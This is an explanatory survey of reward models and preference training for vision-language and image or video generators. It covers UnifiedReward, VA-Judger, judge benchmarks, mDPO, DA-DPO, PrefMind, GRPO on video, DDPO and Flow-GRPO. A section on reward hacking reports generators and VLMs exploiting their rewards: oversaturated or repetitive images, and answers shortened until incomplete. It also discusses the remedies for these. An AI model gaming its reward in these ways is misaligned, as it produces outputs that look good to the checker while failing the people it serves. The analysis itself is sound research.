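Most early reward models judged one kind of task. In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained UnifiedReward to judge four kinds of output: generated images, generated video, answers about images, and answers about video. They combined existing datasets into a set of about 236,000 examples.

| What UnifiedReward judges | Ranked pairs | Scored outputs |
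| --- | --- | --- |
| Generated images | 36,000 | 32,700 |
| Answers about images | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Generated video | 10,000 | 56,600 |
| Answers about video | 17,000 | 34,000 |

UnifiedReward writes its verdicts as text instead of using a special layer for scores. Wang and colleagues built it by fine-tuning LLaVA-OneVision 7B, an open VLM. For a pair of images, videos or answers, the model is trained to write a sentence stating which is better. For a single output, it is trained to write a score on the original dataset's scale, which the instructions specify. The training data kept any reasons that the original datasets gave for their labels, so the model can also explain a verdict. A verdict takes about one second, or about three with a short explanation.

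UnifiedReward can then produce DPO data for other models. Suppose an image generator makes ten pictures for one prompt. UnifiedReward splits them into five pairs and picks a winner in each. It then scores all ten separately. The highest-scoring winner becomes the preferred picture, and the lowest-scoring loser becomes the rejected one.

The ranking step changes the result only when rankings and scores disagree, because otherwise the picture with the highest score would also win its pair. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the image generator SDXL averaged 57.8 on PickScore, a reward model for images, before training. The average rose to 60.9 with pairs chosen by score alone, 62.9 with ranking alone and 68.3 with both. The higher average with both suggests that UnifiedReward's scores and rankings often contradict each other. However, these tests used one reward model to evaluate training based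 on another, without a human check.

### Does learning several tasks together help?

Wang and colleagues argue that learning one judging task helps a model with others. For example, learning to check an answer against a photograph should help it check a generated picture against its prompt. To test this, they trained separate models on each task, as well as versions that repeated the same data until those models had received as many updates as UnifiedReward. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

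| Benchmark | Before training | One task | One task, more updates | All four tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VL-RewardBench (answers about images) | 29.6 | 47.4 | 49.0 | 66.1 |
| ShareGPTVideo (answers about video) | 48.2 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 84.0 |
| GenAI-Bench (generated images) | 53.2 | 64.0 | 65.0 | 70.9 |
| VideoGen-RewardBench (generated video) | 50.2 | 62.4 | 63.1 | 79.3 |

Wang and colleagues label the last row GenAI-Bench in this experiment, but the numbers match their VideoGen-RewardBench results elsewhere.

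The gains are large, but the single-task model trained repeatedly on 50,000 examples, while the model it was compared with saw 236,000 different ones. A fairer test would give the single-task model just as many distinct examples.

Another of their experiments comes closer to that test. With only 10,000 examples of each task, 40,000 in total, the joint model scored 58.1 on judging answers about images. The single-task model scored 47.4 with 50,000 examples of that task. The joint model also did better on generated video, where the single-task model had 66,600 examples. On the other two tasks, it came within two points of the single-task models despite having far fewer examples of each. Wang and colleagues don't make this comparison, and the mix of pairs and scores may differ between the runs, but the results suggest that the benefit doesn't come only from more data.

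In the same experiment, when Wang and colleagues raised the other three tasks to 30,000 examples each but left video generation at 10,000, accuracy on generated video fell from 71.5 to 69.8 percent. It rose to 72.9 percent once all four tasks had 30,000.

Jin and colleagues found much less mutual benefit. They trained one model only on preferences about generated images and video, and another on a full mixture that also included text and answers about images. The full-mixture model scored slightly lower on generated images (58.4 against 58.9 percent) and generated video (64.1 against 64.8 percent), but higher on generated audio, which was absent from the training data. Its accuracy on audio, counting ties as a possible answer, rose from 21.9 percent before training to 64.0 percent, compared with 56.9 percent for the model trained only on images and video.

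### VA-Judger: judging picture and sound together

A joint judge can also catch mismatches between picture and sound. Separate judges for each can both give high scores to a clip of a dog meowing. *VA-Judger* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model that takes the prompt and two clips with their audio. It scores each clip from 1 to 10 on five criteria, including audio quality and consistency between sound and picture, explains the scores and picks the better clip.

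Huang and colleagues trained it in three stages, starting from the open model Qwen3-Omni:

1. The model learned the format from 4,390 easy pairs, in which the clips came from two generators of clearly different quality. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the example judgements.
2. Annotators labelled 9,146 hard pairs, in which both clips came from the same generator, and marked the qualities that decided their choice. Gemini wrote judgements for these too, but Huang and colleagues kept only the 4,436 that matched the annotators on both the choice and the reasons.
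3. The model then practised with GRPO. Half of the reward was for the right choice, and half for giving the preferred clip a higher score on the qualities the annotator had marked.

Suppose an annotator prefers clip 1 for its audio quality and its match with the prompt. If the model also chooses clip 1 but gives it a higher score only for audio quality, the reward is ½ · (1 + ½) = 0.75. The model therefore gets less reward for a correct choice when some of its scores are wrong.

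VA-Judger matched human judgments on 68.4 percent of 1,150 test pairs, compared with 57.8 percent for Qwen3-Omni using the same kind of written reasoning and 58.7 percent for the best combination of seven automatic metrics. On clips from generators not in the training data, such as Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, VA-Judger's accuracy fell to 63.4 percent.

The human labels probably helped most on hard pairs. In small pilot studies, Gemini agreed with annotators on 80 percent of easy pairs but 60 percent of hard ones. VA-Judger scored 76.3 percent on easy test pairs and 66.0 percent on hard ones from familiar generators, although the pilot studies used different pairs.

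### How accurate current judges are

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tested judges on 5,211 comparisons of answers from vision-language models, and the best judge reached 72 percent accuracy. Later benchmarks added generated images, video and sound. Random guessing would give 50 percent for every score in the table.

| Benchmark | Contents | Human agreement | Best judge tested |
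| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | 4,000 pairs: image generation, image editing, mixed text and images, visual reasoning | 95.6% on the first three tasks, after filtering | Gemini 3 Pro, 74–80% depending on the task |
| Omni-RewardBench | 3,725 pairs: nine tasks with text, images, video, audio and 3D objects | three annotators per pair, conflicting labels removed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 76.7% without ties |
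| IsoVRBench | 8,000 pairs of generated clips | 96.4% agreement with the intended label | VideoReward, 73.3% |

For *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) collected outputs from 23 models and agents. For the three generation tasks, they had nine AI judges compare every pair in both orders, because judges tend to favour whichever output comes first. They discarded pairs on which at least 90 percent of the verdicts agreed. Three annotators judged the rest, and the researchers then removed pairs on which the annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear preference.

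This selection exaggerates the gap between people and AI judges, because it removes pairs that are easy for AI judges and pairs that are hard for people. It can also hide mistakes that nearly all AI judges make, since they agree on those pairs too. Comparing AI judges with each other on the same pairs is more informative. GPT-5 averaged 72.2 percent over the four tasks and GPT-4o 59.7 percent. ImageReward, one of the reward models that Wang and colleagues used to measure improvements in image generation, scored only 54.0 percent on generated images.

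Annotators wrote a criterion for each comparison in Omni-RewardBench, so the better output can change with what the user wants. When ties are allowed, GPT-4o averages 67.8 percent on the seven tasks that both it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, and Claude averages 66.5 percent. Jin and colleagues rank Claude first because GPT-4o's overall average, 64.6 percent, includes two audio tasks that Claude's leaves out.

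Each pair in IsoVRBench, by Li and colleagues, consists of a generated clip and a copy with one change, such as being cut into six segments and shuffled. The original is better by construction, and human raters only had to confirm that the change was visible. They preferred the original in every shuffled pair they saw. VideoReward, the model that Liu and colleagues trained on their video comparisons, ranked the original higher in 60.8 percent of shuffled pairs, and two later versions of UnifiedReward did so in 52.6 and 47.7 percent. Giving the models more frames raised VideoReward's accuracy to 66.1 percent but lowered GPT-4.1's.

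Older video benchmarks miss this weakness because they compare clips from different generators. On GenAI-Bench, Li and colleagues could predict 74.1 percent of the human choices knowing only which generator made each clip. UnifiedReward's good results on such benchmarks therefore don't show that it follows what happens in a video.

Newer models still make many mistakes on single outputs. *PixelBench* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to score pixel art, and the model's rankings correlated with human rankings at 0.53 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement. If there are no ties, the model and people order about 77 percent of pairs the same way. In *VibeVideoBench* (2026), AI judges agreed with people on 70 to 73 percent of pairs of videos. The judges could rank whole systems reliably over hundreds of tasks because errors on single videos partly average out. However, reinforcement learning uses the score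 of each video, including any error in it.

### Reward hacking and what reduces it

Reward hacking can make generated pictures oversaturated or repetitive while their scores rise. If people usually preferred the more colourful picture in the pairs used to train a reward model, and none of those pictures was garish, the model may learn that more colour is always better. An image generator trained on its scores will then keep increasing the saturation until faces turn orange. The generator might also use one high-scoring composition, such as a centred portrait with a blurred background, for every prompt. Detecting either problem requires new human judgements or a measure not used in training.

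Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, name fragile reward design as one of the three main obstacles to using reinforcement learning on diffusion models in practice. Huang and colleagues measured a likely example in video with sound. An earlier method, OmniNFT, had trained the generator LTX-2 on several separate metrics, including DeSync, an automatic estimate of how far sound and picture are out of step. Huang and colleagues kept the training method but replaced the metrics with VA-Judger. Twenty people then chose the best of three clips for each of 200 prompts.

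| | LTX-2 | Trained on separate metrics | Trained on VA-Judger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeSync (lower is better) | 0.430 | 0.226 | 0.592 |
| Match between text and video (higher is better) | 0.303 | 0.279 | 0.310 |
| Share of human choices | 10.1% | 27.6% | 62.3% |

Training on separate metrics, as OmniNFT does, produced by far the best DeSync value, but the videos matched their prompts slightly less well than before, and people preferred clips from the model trained with VA-Judger. Huang and colleagues see this as a sign of reward hacking. That can only be part of the explanation, because people also chose the OmniNFT clips almost three times as often as those from the original LTX-2. The separate metrics did improve the videos, but less than a judge trained on human comparisons of whole clips.

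Another remedy is to avoid a learned judge wherever a program can check the answer. Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, trained VLMs with both rule-based rewards and a reward model. For example, a rule can check a count of the cups on a shelf, while a reward model scores a description of the shelf. Rules could check about three quarters of their 21,192 training questions. The average score on three visual math benchmarks rose from 39.3 to 42.3 with the reward model alone, and to 44.4 with the combination.

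The combined reward had its own loophole. As the reward rose, the answers became shorter and often incomplete. Gulhane and Indurthi therefore added a penalty for wrong answers that were shorter than the shortest correct answer in the same group:

penalty = −clip(length of shortest correct answer − length of wrong answer, 0, maximum)

If the shortest correct answer has 120 tokens, a wrong answer of 50 tokens gets a penalty of 70 or the maximum penalty, whichever is smaller. A wrong answer of 130 tokens gets no penalty. The penalty stopped answers from getting shorter. When added to a reward for correct formatting, it raised accuracy on MathVerse from 41.9 to 44.5 but lowered it on MATH-Vision from 25.9 to 24.1.

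### One judge for every modality

The results so far support sharing a judge when a modality has little preference data of its own, like audio in Jin and colleagues' experiment, or when quality depends on how modalities fit together, as in VA-Judger. A shared judge can also be easier to maintain than four separate ones. For generated images, though, the extra gain from sharing was modest. When Wang and colleagues trained SDXL on pairs from a judge that had learned only about generated images, they got about four fifths of the PickScore improvement that UnifiedReward achieved.

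A single bias in the judge can affect every model trained on its verdicts. Hu and colleagues found one such bias in visual reasoning, where an answer can include sketches or edited images. Judges agreed with people 28 to 49 percentage points more often when the better answer contained an image than when it contained only text. A model trained on those verdicts could learn to add pictures that don't help. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026) used one AI judge for several kinds of output. The judge agreed with people on 66.5 percent of verdicts about images and 74.4 percent about video. Most of the outputs that it accepted and people rejected were image or video edits that had not stayed faithful to the original.

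Separate judges don't remove this risk if they have similar weaknesses. GPT-4.1 and the open VLM Qwen3-VL-8B, neither trained as a video reward model, recognised the shuffled clips in only 58.9 and 57.1 percent of cases, respectively. A vote among such judges would probably repeat the mistake.

Controlled pairs can help train reward models as well as test them. Li and colleagues generated 160,000 such pairs without human labels and trained VideoReward further on them. Its accuracy on human-labelled comparisons from VBench-2.0, a separate video benchmark, rose from 56.3 to 63.5 percent.

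## Training models that read images and video and answer in text

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of a vision-language model (VLM) uses the same loss as SFT on text, with an image added to the context. *RLLaVA* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) defines such a model's input as any sequence of words and images, and its output as words only. The loss therefore covers only the tokens of the example answer.

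Suppose the input is the 256 image vectors from the photograph of a shelf, followed by the question "How many cups are on the shelf?", and the example answer is "There are four cups." If that answer has five tokens, the loss has five terms, one for each token, and none for the image vectors or the question.

The picture still affects training, because each of the five terms depends on it. If the model gives "four" too little probability, the correction passes back through the backbone, the projector and the image encoder. Developers choose which of these parts can change. They can start with the projector alone, as the developers of VectraYX-Vision-1B did, then train the whole backbone or use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) mentions other teams that unfroze the image encoder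 to improve the model's perception.

If the backbone stays frozen, its answers to text-only requests cannot change, because those requests never pass through the encoder or the projector. Training the backbone changes weights that it also uses for text, so skills that the new data doesn't exercise can weaken, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One way to limit this is to mix text-only examples into the data.

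### SFT against reinforcement learning on new visual tasks

Chu and colleagues compared SFT with reinforcement learning on two tasks, each with a text version and an image version. In a card game, the model has to combine the values of four cards into an equation that gives 24. In a navigation task, it follows written directions through city streets and has to recognise landmarks on the way.

Llama-3.2-Vision-11B first went through SFT on each task. Training then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or PPO, using equal amounts of computation. A program checked the answers and supplied the reward for PPO. The model could use the program's feedback to try again.

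The tests changed either the rules or the images used in training. The jack, queen and king, which had all counted as 10, now counted as 11, 12 and 13. Compass directions such as "north" became relative ones such as "left". Red cards replaced black ones, and cities around the world replaced New York. The prompt stated the new rules. The table gives the percentage of correct results.

| What changed | Input | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After PPO |
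| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card values | text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values | image | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Direction words | text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Direction words | image | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card colour | image | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | image | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

PPO improved the result in every row, and SFT made it worse. In the text version of the navigation task, SFT reduced the result from 80.8 to 1.3 percent, which shows that narrow SFT can destroy a skill almost completely. That run used text for both training and testing, so it doesn't measure how training on pictures affects text skills.

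Some of the other numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The three percentages in the last row are all multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests the test had 18 routes, so the drop after SFT may come from a single route. When the cards were shown as images, SFT also did worse than PPO under the original rules. Chu and colleagues tried ten more SFT runs, varying the learning rate and which parts of the model were trained, and none improved the way PPO did. The comparison for that task is therefore between a PPO model that learned the game and an SFT model that largely failed to learn it.

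Chu and colleagues suspect that this failure occurred because the model fitted the many reasoning tokens and neglected the few that depended on the picture. The SFT loss has one term per token, so if an example answer has 60 tokens and only four name the cards, recognition supplies one fifteenth of the terms. The model's accuracy at recognising cards fell with more SFT and rose with more PPO.

Reinforcement learning still needed a first round of SFT, though. Without it, every PPO run on the text version of the card game failed, because the model wrote long, rambling answers from which the program could extract nothing to reward. PPO also could not restore performance under the new rules when it started from a checkpoint with too much SFT. Allowing more attempts helped. With ten rounds of checking, PPO improved the score under the new card values by 5.99 points, compared with 0.48 points with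 one round.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL generalizes better and proposes to close the gap by filtering the SFT examples. It also points to cases where small models trained on a stronger model's answers reasoned better than models trained with RL.

Data selection probably explains part of the gap. GRPO effectively skips prompts on which the sampled answers are all right or all wrong. In PPO, the advantages shrink when the outcome matches what the value model predicted. SFT trains the model on every example, including those it already answers well and those far beyond its ability. A fair comparison would therefore give SFT a filtered dataset too.

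### Hallucination as the first target

Early preference training for vision-language models aimed to reduce hallucination. In 2023, LLaVA-RLHF used reinforcement learning with a reward model that received extra factual information, and RLHF-V used human corrections as training data. Hallucination was a suitable target for both methods because annotators could check each statement against the image.

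Hallucination is also fairly easy to measure. Object HalBench, a common benchmark, counts the share of image descriptions that mention at least one object that is not in the image. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) collected earlier results on this benchmark in *mDPO*, but caution that they are not directly comparable. In those results, LLaVA-1.5 with 13 billion parameters hallucinated in 46.3 percent of descriptions, and RLHF-V in 12.2 percent.

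A model can improve this number by mentioning fewer objects, since any of them could be wrong. AMBER, another benchmark, therefore also measures coverage, the share of a picture's objects that the description mentions. RLHF-V covered 46.1 percent and LLaVA-1.5 covered 51.0 percent. Some of the improvement may have come from mentioning fewer objects, though the drop in coverage is much smaller than the drop in hallucination.

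### When the model ignores the picture

Preference training can also teach a model which answers sound better, regardless of what the picture shows. Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind UnifiedReward) tested this on Bunny-v1.0-3B, a VLM with 3 billion parameters. They trained it with DPO on 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback, once with the images and once without.

The two versions scored about the same on MMHalBench, a set of questions on which GPT-4 grades answers from 0 to 6, with the version trained without images slightly ahead. The images in the training data evidently contributed little to what this benchmark measures. The similar scores don't prove that the model trained with images ignored them, because two models can get the same score with different answers.

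A model can lower the DPO loss without using the image. Suppose the preferred answer is "There are four cups on the shelf" and the rejected one is "There are five cups and a steaming kettle on the shelf." If most rejected answers in the data are longer and mention more objects, the model can lower the loss by making short, plain answers more likely for every photograph, without counting the cups.

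Wang and colleagues added a term that compares the same answer under two pictures. Write m for the true picture, m′ for an altered one, and h(y; m) for the log-ratio of answer y given picture m and the question. The new term is:

conditional loss = − log σ( β · (h(y_w; m) − h(y_w; m′)) )

The answer is the same on both sides of the comparison, so its style cancels out. The model can lower this loss only by making the preferred answer more likely with the true picture than with the altered one, relative to the reference model.

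The table compares two imaginary models after some training, with β = 0.1. The altered picture is a small crop of the photograph that shows one cup.

| | Learned only the style | Uses the picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-ratio of the preferred answer, true picture | +2 | +2 |
| Log-ratio of the rejected answer, true picture | −1 | −1 |
| Log-ratio of the preferred answer, altered picture | +2 | −1 |
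| DPO loss | 0.554 | 0.554 |
| Conditional loss | 0.693 | 0.554 |

The DPO loss is the same for these models. The conditional loss is still at its starting value of log 2 for the model that learned only the style, so training on it continues to push that model to use the picture.

The full method, mDPO, adds the DPO loss, the conditional loss and an anchor:

anchor loss = − log σ( β · h(y_w; m) − δ )

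The anchor counters DPO's tendency to let the preferred answer become less likely. Wang and colleagues set δ = 0. With β = 0.1, the anchor loss is then 0.598 when the preferred answer's log-ratio is +2 and 0.744 when it is −1.

| Model and training | MMHalBench score | Object HalBench, descriptions with hallucinations | AMBER coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bunny-v1.0-3B | 2.11 | 43.0% | 75.6% |
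| with DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% | 74.1% |
| with mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.19 | 54.7% | 51.8% |
| with DPO | 2.14 | 49.0% | 55.1% |
| with mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7% | 52.4% |

Part of Bunny's improvement again came with lower coverage. LLaVA's result is better evidence that the method makes descriptions more accurate, because its hallucinations fell by a third while its coverage stayed slightly above the starting value.

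Most of the improvement came from the conditional term. Bunny hallucinated in 40.3 percent of descriptions when trained without it, and in 34.3 percent when trained without the anchor. On MMHalBench, Bunny gained most on questions with a false premise about the picture, scoring 0.83 before training, 1.50 with DPO and 4.17 with mDPO. On questions about attributes such as colour, however, its score fell from 3.92 to 3.25 with DPO and 3.08 with mDPO.

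The choice of altered picture also affects the results. Wang and colleagues got the best results with random crops of 0 to 20 percent of the original, which they say leave too little visual information to support the answer. Using an unrelated picture instead raised the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 27.0 to 40.7 percent. An unrelated picture is easy to recognise as wrong, so the model can satisfy the loss without using the picture's details. Crops leave some room for this too, because the model might detect that the picture is only a fragment and become less confident about every detailed answer.

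### Weighting pairs by difficulty

Plain DPO can also damage a VLM's other skills. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, attribute this to preference pairs that are too easy, such as an accurate description and one with an obviously made-up detail. In their analysis, the model quickly learned to separate such pairs and made less progress on pairs with subtle differences.

Qiu and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each preference pair without training another model. They score both answers with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, and compute the log-probability of each answer with a VLM. For each model, a large gap in favour of the preferred answer marks the pair as easy. They convert the two gaps to values between 0 and 1 and take a weighted average, with more weight on whichever model picks the preferred answer more often. They then multiply β by one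 plus this average. With their β of 0.2, the hardest pairs get a value close to 0.2 and the easiest close to 0.4.

Easy pairs get the larger β, so a smaller change in the model is enough to lower their loss by a given amount. To bring the loss down to 0.1, the gap between the two log-ratios has to reach about 11.3 for the hardest pairs but only 5.6 for the easiest. Easy pairs push the model harder than hard pairs at first, and less hard once the gap exceeds about 4.4. The method therefore works more like stopping early on easy pairs than like the down-weighting that Qiu and colleagues describe.

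| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Before training | DPO | DA-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMBER, answers with hallucinations (lower is better) | 36.4 | 35.7 | 28.0 |
| AMBER coverage | 51.0 | 58.4 | 57.4 |
| LLaVA-Bench, open questions about images | 63.8 | 70.5 | 75.4 |
| GQA, visual reasoning | 62.0 | 45.3 | 59.8 |
| SEED-Bench, multiple-choice questions | 66.1 | 57.8 | 64.8 |

DPO improved open-ended answers here but lowered the model's GQA score by 16.7 points. DA-DPO avoided most of that loss. The DPO column comes from weights that another team released, so differences in training could explain some of the gap between the two methods. Qiu and colleagues found a similar pattern in two other VLMs. On SEED-Bench, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA's score fell from 67.5 to 53.5 with DPO and to 61.4 with DA-DPO.

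Their own checks leave some doubt about the measure of difficulty. When they trained with plain DPO on one quarter of the pairs at a time, the quarter the VLM rated hardest gave the worst hallucination rate on AMBER (35.4 percent, versus 30.5 to 32.4 percent for the others). They suspect that some of these pairs are mislabelled, with the correct answer marked as "rejected". If so, a method that keeps learning from the hardest pairs will also reinforce these errors.

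mDPO's comparison of pictures seems to reduce hallucination more than DA-DPO's weighting does. Qiu and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback, following the set-up of Wang and colleagues. DA-DPO lowered the hallucination rate on AMBER to 29.7 percent, from 34.5 percent with plain DPO, while mDPO had reached 24.5 percent. On Object HalBench, the rate was 48.3 percent with DA-DPO and 35.7 percent with mDPO. The two methods change different parts of the loss, so developers could combine them.

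### Two models that discuss each pair

DPO learns from answers that someone collected in advance. Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Scoring*, instead train two copies of the same VLM, a Generator and a Critic, on discussions that the models produce during training. They call the method PrefMind. For each human-labelled pair, it works as follows:

1. The Critic looks at the picture, the question and both answers, then writes a critique and picks the better answer.
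2. The Generator reads the critique and makes its own choice, with reasons.
3. The Critic reads those reasons and may change its choice.
4. If the Generator and the revised Critic both agree with the human label, the Generator writes an improved version of the preferred answer. The Critic compares it with the original, and the result determines the Generator's reward.

A choice that matches the human label earns +1, and a wrong one earns −1. If the Critic corrects an initial mistake, it gets another 0.5, and so does the Generator if its own choice was right. If the Critic abandons a correct choice, it loses another point. This gives each model an incentive to check the other's critique instead of agreeing with it.

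Zou and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models of three sizes on 39,369 pairs. Of these, 30,000 came from align-anything-200k and the rest were about safety. The table gives the average over eight measures of answer quality and safety.

| Model size | Before training | DPO | PPO | GRPO | PrefMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 billion | 56.9 | 60.4 | 59.2 | 61.3 | 59.3 |
| 4 billion | 70.9 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 70.5 | 73.3 |
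| 8 billion | 72.9 | 73.4 | 74.7 | 71.3 | 76.4 |

PrefMind did best at the two larger model sizes but trailed GRPO and DPO at the smallest. Zou and colleagues suggest that a small model may be unable to interpret preferences well enough to benefit from discussing them.

At 4 billion parameters, PrefMind's lead over GRPO depends on a single measure, the share of answers that are both safe and useful. GRPO lowered this share from 40.7 to 9.6 percent, while PrefMind raised it to 43.7 percent. On the other seven measures, GRPO averages 79.2 and PrefMind 77.5. GRPO's failure on the first measure is serious, but it doesn't show that discussion produces better answers in general. At 8 billion parameters, PrefMind leads GRPO with or without that measure.

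All methods used the same pairs but different amounts of computation. PrefMind trains two models and has them generate several judgements for every pair. GPT-4.1 graded the outputs on benchmarks that needed a judge, so the results partly reflect its preferences.

Using a separate model for each role seems to matter. The average improved by 2.43 points with two models, but by only 0.42 when one 4-billion-parameter model played both roles. It is less clear that the discussion helps, since the Critic's revised choices during training were less accurate than its initial ones.

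### Rewards that a program can check

GRPO can also train a model without preference data when a program can check the answer, such as the number of cups in a photograph. This avoids the disagreement in preference labels and the errors of a reward model, but it leaves out much of what people care about, such as whether an answer is clear, polite or suitably detailed. The program also usually checks only the final answer, so a model that describes five cups and then answers 4 gets the full reward if 4 is correct.

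Many visual tasks allow partial credit. If a user asks when a dog catches a ball in a video, a program can compute the reward by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true intervals by the total time the two cover. For a true interval of 10 to 20 seconds and a prediction of 12 to 24 seconds, the overlap is 8 seconds and the total is 14, so the reward is 0.57. The same calculation works for boxes drawn around objects. Partial credit helps GRPO because sampled answers can receive different rewards even when none is exactly right.

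Open-ended questions fit this scheme less well. Gulhane and Indurthi used a reward model for them, and also tried a substitute that needs less compute, a 22-million-parameter model that measures how similar an answer is to a reference answer. This smaller model compares the two texts without using the image, so it can give a low score to an accurate answer that mentions something missing from the reference.

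Checkable rewards don't guarantee that a model uses the picture either. On a question with four options, guessing earns the reward a quarter of the time, and more often if the wording hints at the answer. In the card game used by Chu and colleagues, only the picture showed which cards the model had, so it couldn't win regularly without reading them. This may be why its visual recognition improved with PPO. Getting the same effect elsewhere requires questions that a model can't answer from the text alone.

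### Video

For video, the developer must also choose which frames the model sees. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyVideoR1*, trained a VLM with GRPO on two frames per second, up to 128 frames per clip, which covers 64 seconds. If the program spreads 128 frames evenly over a ten-minute video, they are 4.7 seconds apart, and a two-second event can fall between them. Rewarding the right answer to a question about that event would teach the model to guess.

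Training on video takes more compute as the number of frames grows. Qin and colleagues allowed up to 262,144 pixels per frame, a quarter of their limit for a single image, but a full clip can still have 32 times as many pixels as an image. GRPO requires even more compute because the model samples several answers for every clip, and the software may decode the same video file again at each stage of training.

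Qin and colleagues avoided the repeated decoding by saving the selected frames to disk in advance. For a ten-minute video, 256 frames take up about 360 megabytes, compared with tens of megabytes for the compressed file. On 32 GPUs, this cut the average training step from 194.5 to 131.9 seconds, making it 1.47 times as fast. More than half of the time saved came from the reference model no longer having to decode the videos again. Their main training run had no KL penalty and so didn't need a reference model. Excluding the reference model's time, the same timings give a speed-up of about 1.25 times.

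The main run started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and used about 100,000 examples from public datasets. Qin and colleagues had the original model try each candidate question eight times and kept only the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. This kind of filtering could also help SFT.

After 200 training steps, which took about 20 hours on 32 H200 GPUs, average accuracy on ten video benchmarks rose from 62.1 to 64.4 percent. The gains varied widely:

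| Benchmark | Main skill | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VideoMathQA | mathematics | +6.7 |
| Video-Holmes | reasoning | +6.6 |
| MVBench | general understanding | +3.5 |
| Video-MME | general understanding | +2.1 |
| LVBench | long videos | +0.7 |

The model matched or beat Alibaba's reasoning version, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on most of the ten benchmarks without that version's extended reasoning. VideoMathQA and Video-Holmes account for more than half of the total gain, so the training seems to have improved reasoning about videos more than perception. The small gain on LVBench fits this interpretation, although the 128-frame limit may also have limited the model's performance on long videos. Qin and colleagues did not train a model with SFT on the same examples, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required reinforcement learning.

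## Training models that produce images and video

DPO and GRPO both use the probability that a model assigns to an output, which is hard to compute for a diffusion or flow model. If the sampler adds randomness at each step, many denoising trajectories can end in the same picture, and nobody can compute the total probability over all of them. If the sampler is deterministic, only one trajectory leads to the picture, but the calculation has to track how the network stretches or squeezes the space around it. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers can only approximate the probability, and that the approximations take a lot of computation or are inexact.

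One common way round this is to use the probability of each denoising step, which is easy to compute. Another is to use the denoising error, which pretraining already minimises, as a stand-in for probability.

### Denoising steps as actions

When PPO trains a language model, each token is an action. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), which instead treats each denoising step as an action.

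At each step, a standard diffusion sampler takes a noisy picture x_t and uses the network to compute a slightly cleaner one, μ. It then adds a little Gaussian noise with a known standard deviation σ_t, which gives the next picture, x_(t−1). The probability of the step follows a bell curve around μ:

log p(x_(t−1) | x_t, c) = − ‖x_(t−1) − μ‖² / (2σ_t²) + constant

Here c is the prompt, and ‖…‖² adds up the squared differences over all the numbers in the picture. DDPO samples a finished picture x_0, scores it with a reward r, and changes the network's weights in this direction:

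DDPO gradient = average of [ r(x_0, c) · sum over t of ∇ log p(x_(t−1) | x_t, c) ]

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights. The higher a picture scores, the more the update raises the probability of every step that led to it. A second version multiplies each term by the step's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. This ratio, clipped as in PPO, allows several updates from one batch of pictures.

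Black and colleagues tested DDPO on Stable Diffusion v1.4. One of their first rewards was the image's JPEG file size, which prompts can't control because captions rarely mention it. When trained to produce smaller files, the model removed backgrounds and smoothed what was left, and when trained to produce larger ones, it added fine noise and sharp edges. When the reward was a predictor of beauty trained on 176,000 human ratings, the model's output changed from realistic pictures to artistic drawings.

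For another reward, the VLM LLaVA described each picture, and a program measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The original model never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have provided no useful reward. The model improved at it because it was also learning from other prompts. Nearly all the pictures also became more cartoon-like, although the reward wasn't designed to encourage this. Black and colleagues suggest that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily. They didn't study what happens when a model is optimised too much for a reward.

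### Flow-GRPO: adding randomness to a flow model

Most recent image generators use flow matching with a deterministic sampler. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) explains that all the randomness then comes from the starting noise. GRPO also needs randomness during sampling, because it has to try different steps and compute the probability of each one.

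Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by adding noise to the sampler. Several of them had also worked on the dataset of 182,000 video comparisons. For a step of size s from noise level t, their update is:

x_(t−s) = x_t − s · v − s · (σ_t² / 2t) · (x_t + (1 − t) · v) + σ_t · √s · z

Here v is the direction that the network predicts, z is fresh Gaussian noise, and σ_t = a · √(t / (1 − t)), where a sets the noise level. The terms x_t − s · v are the ordinary deterministic step. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) points out that x_t + (1 − t) · v is the network's estimate of the original noise. The update therefore removes a little extra old noise and adds some new noise. In theory, the two changes balance so that the distribution of pictures at each noise level stays the same. Liu and colleagues saw no difference in quality between pictures from the two samplers at 40 steps.

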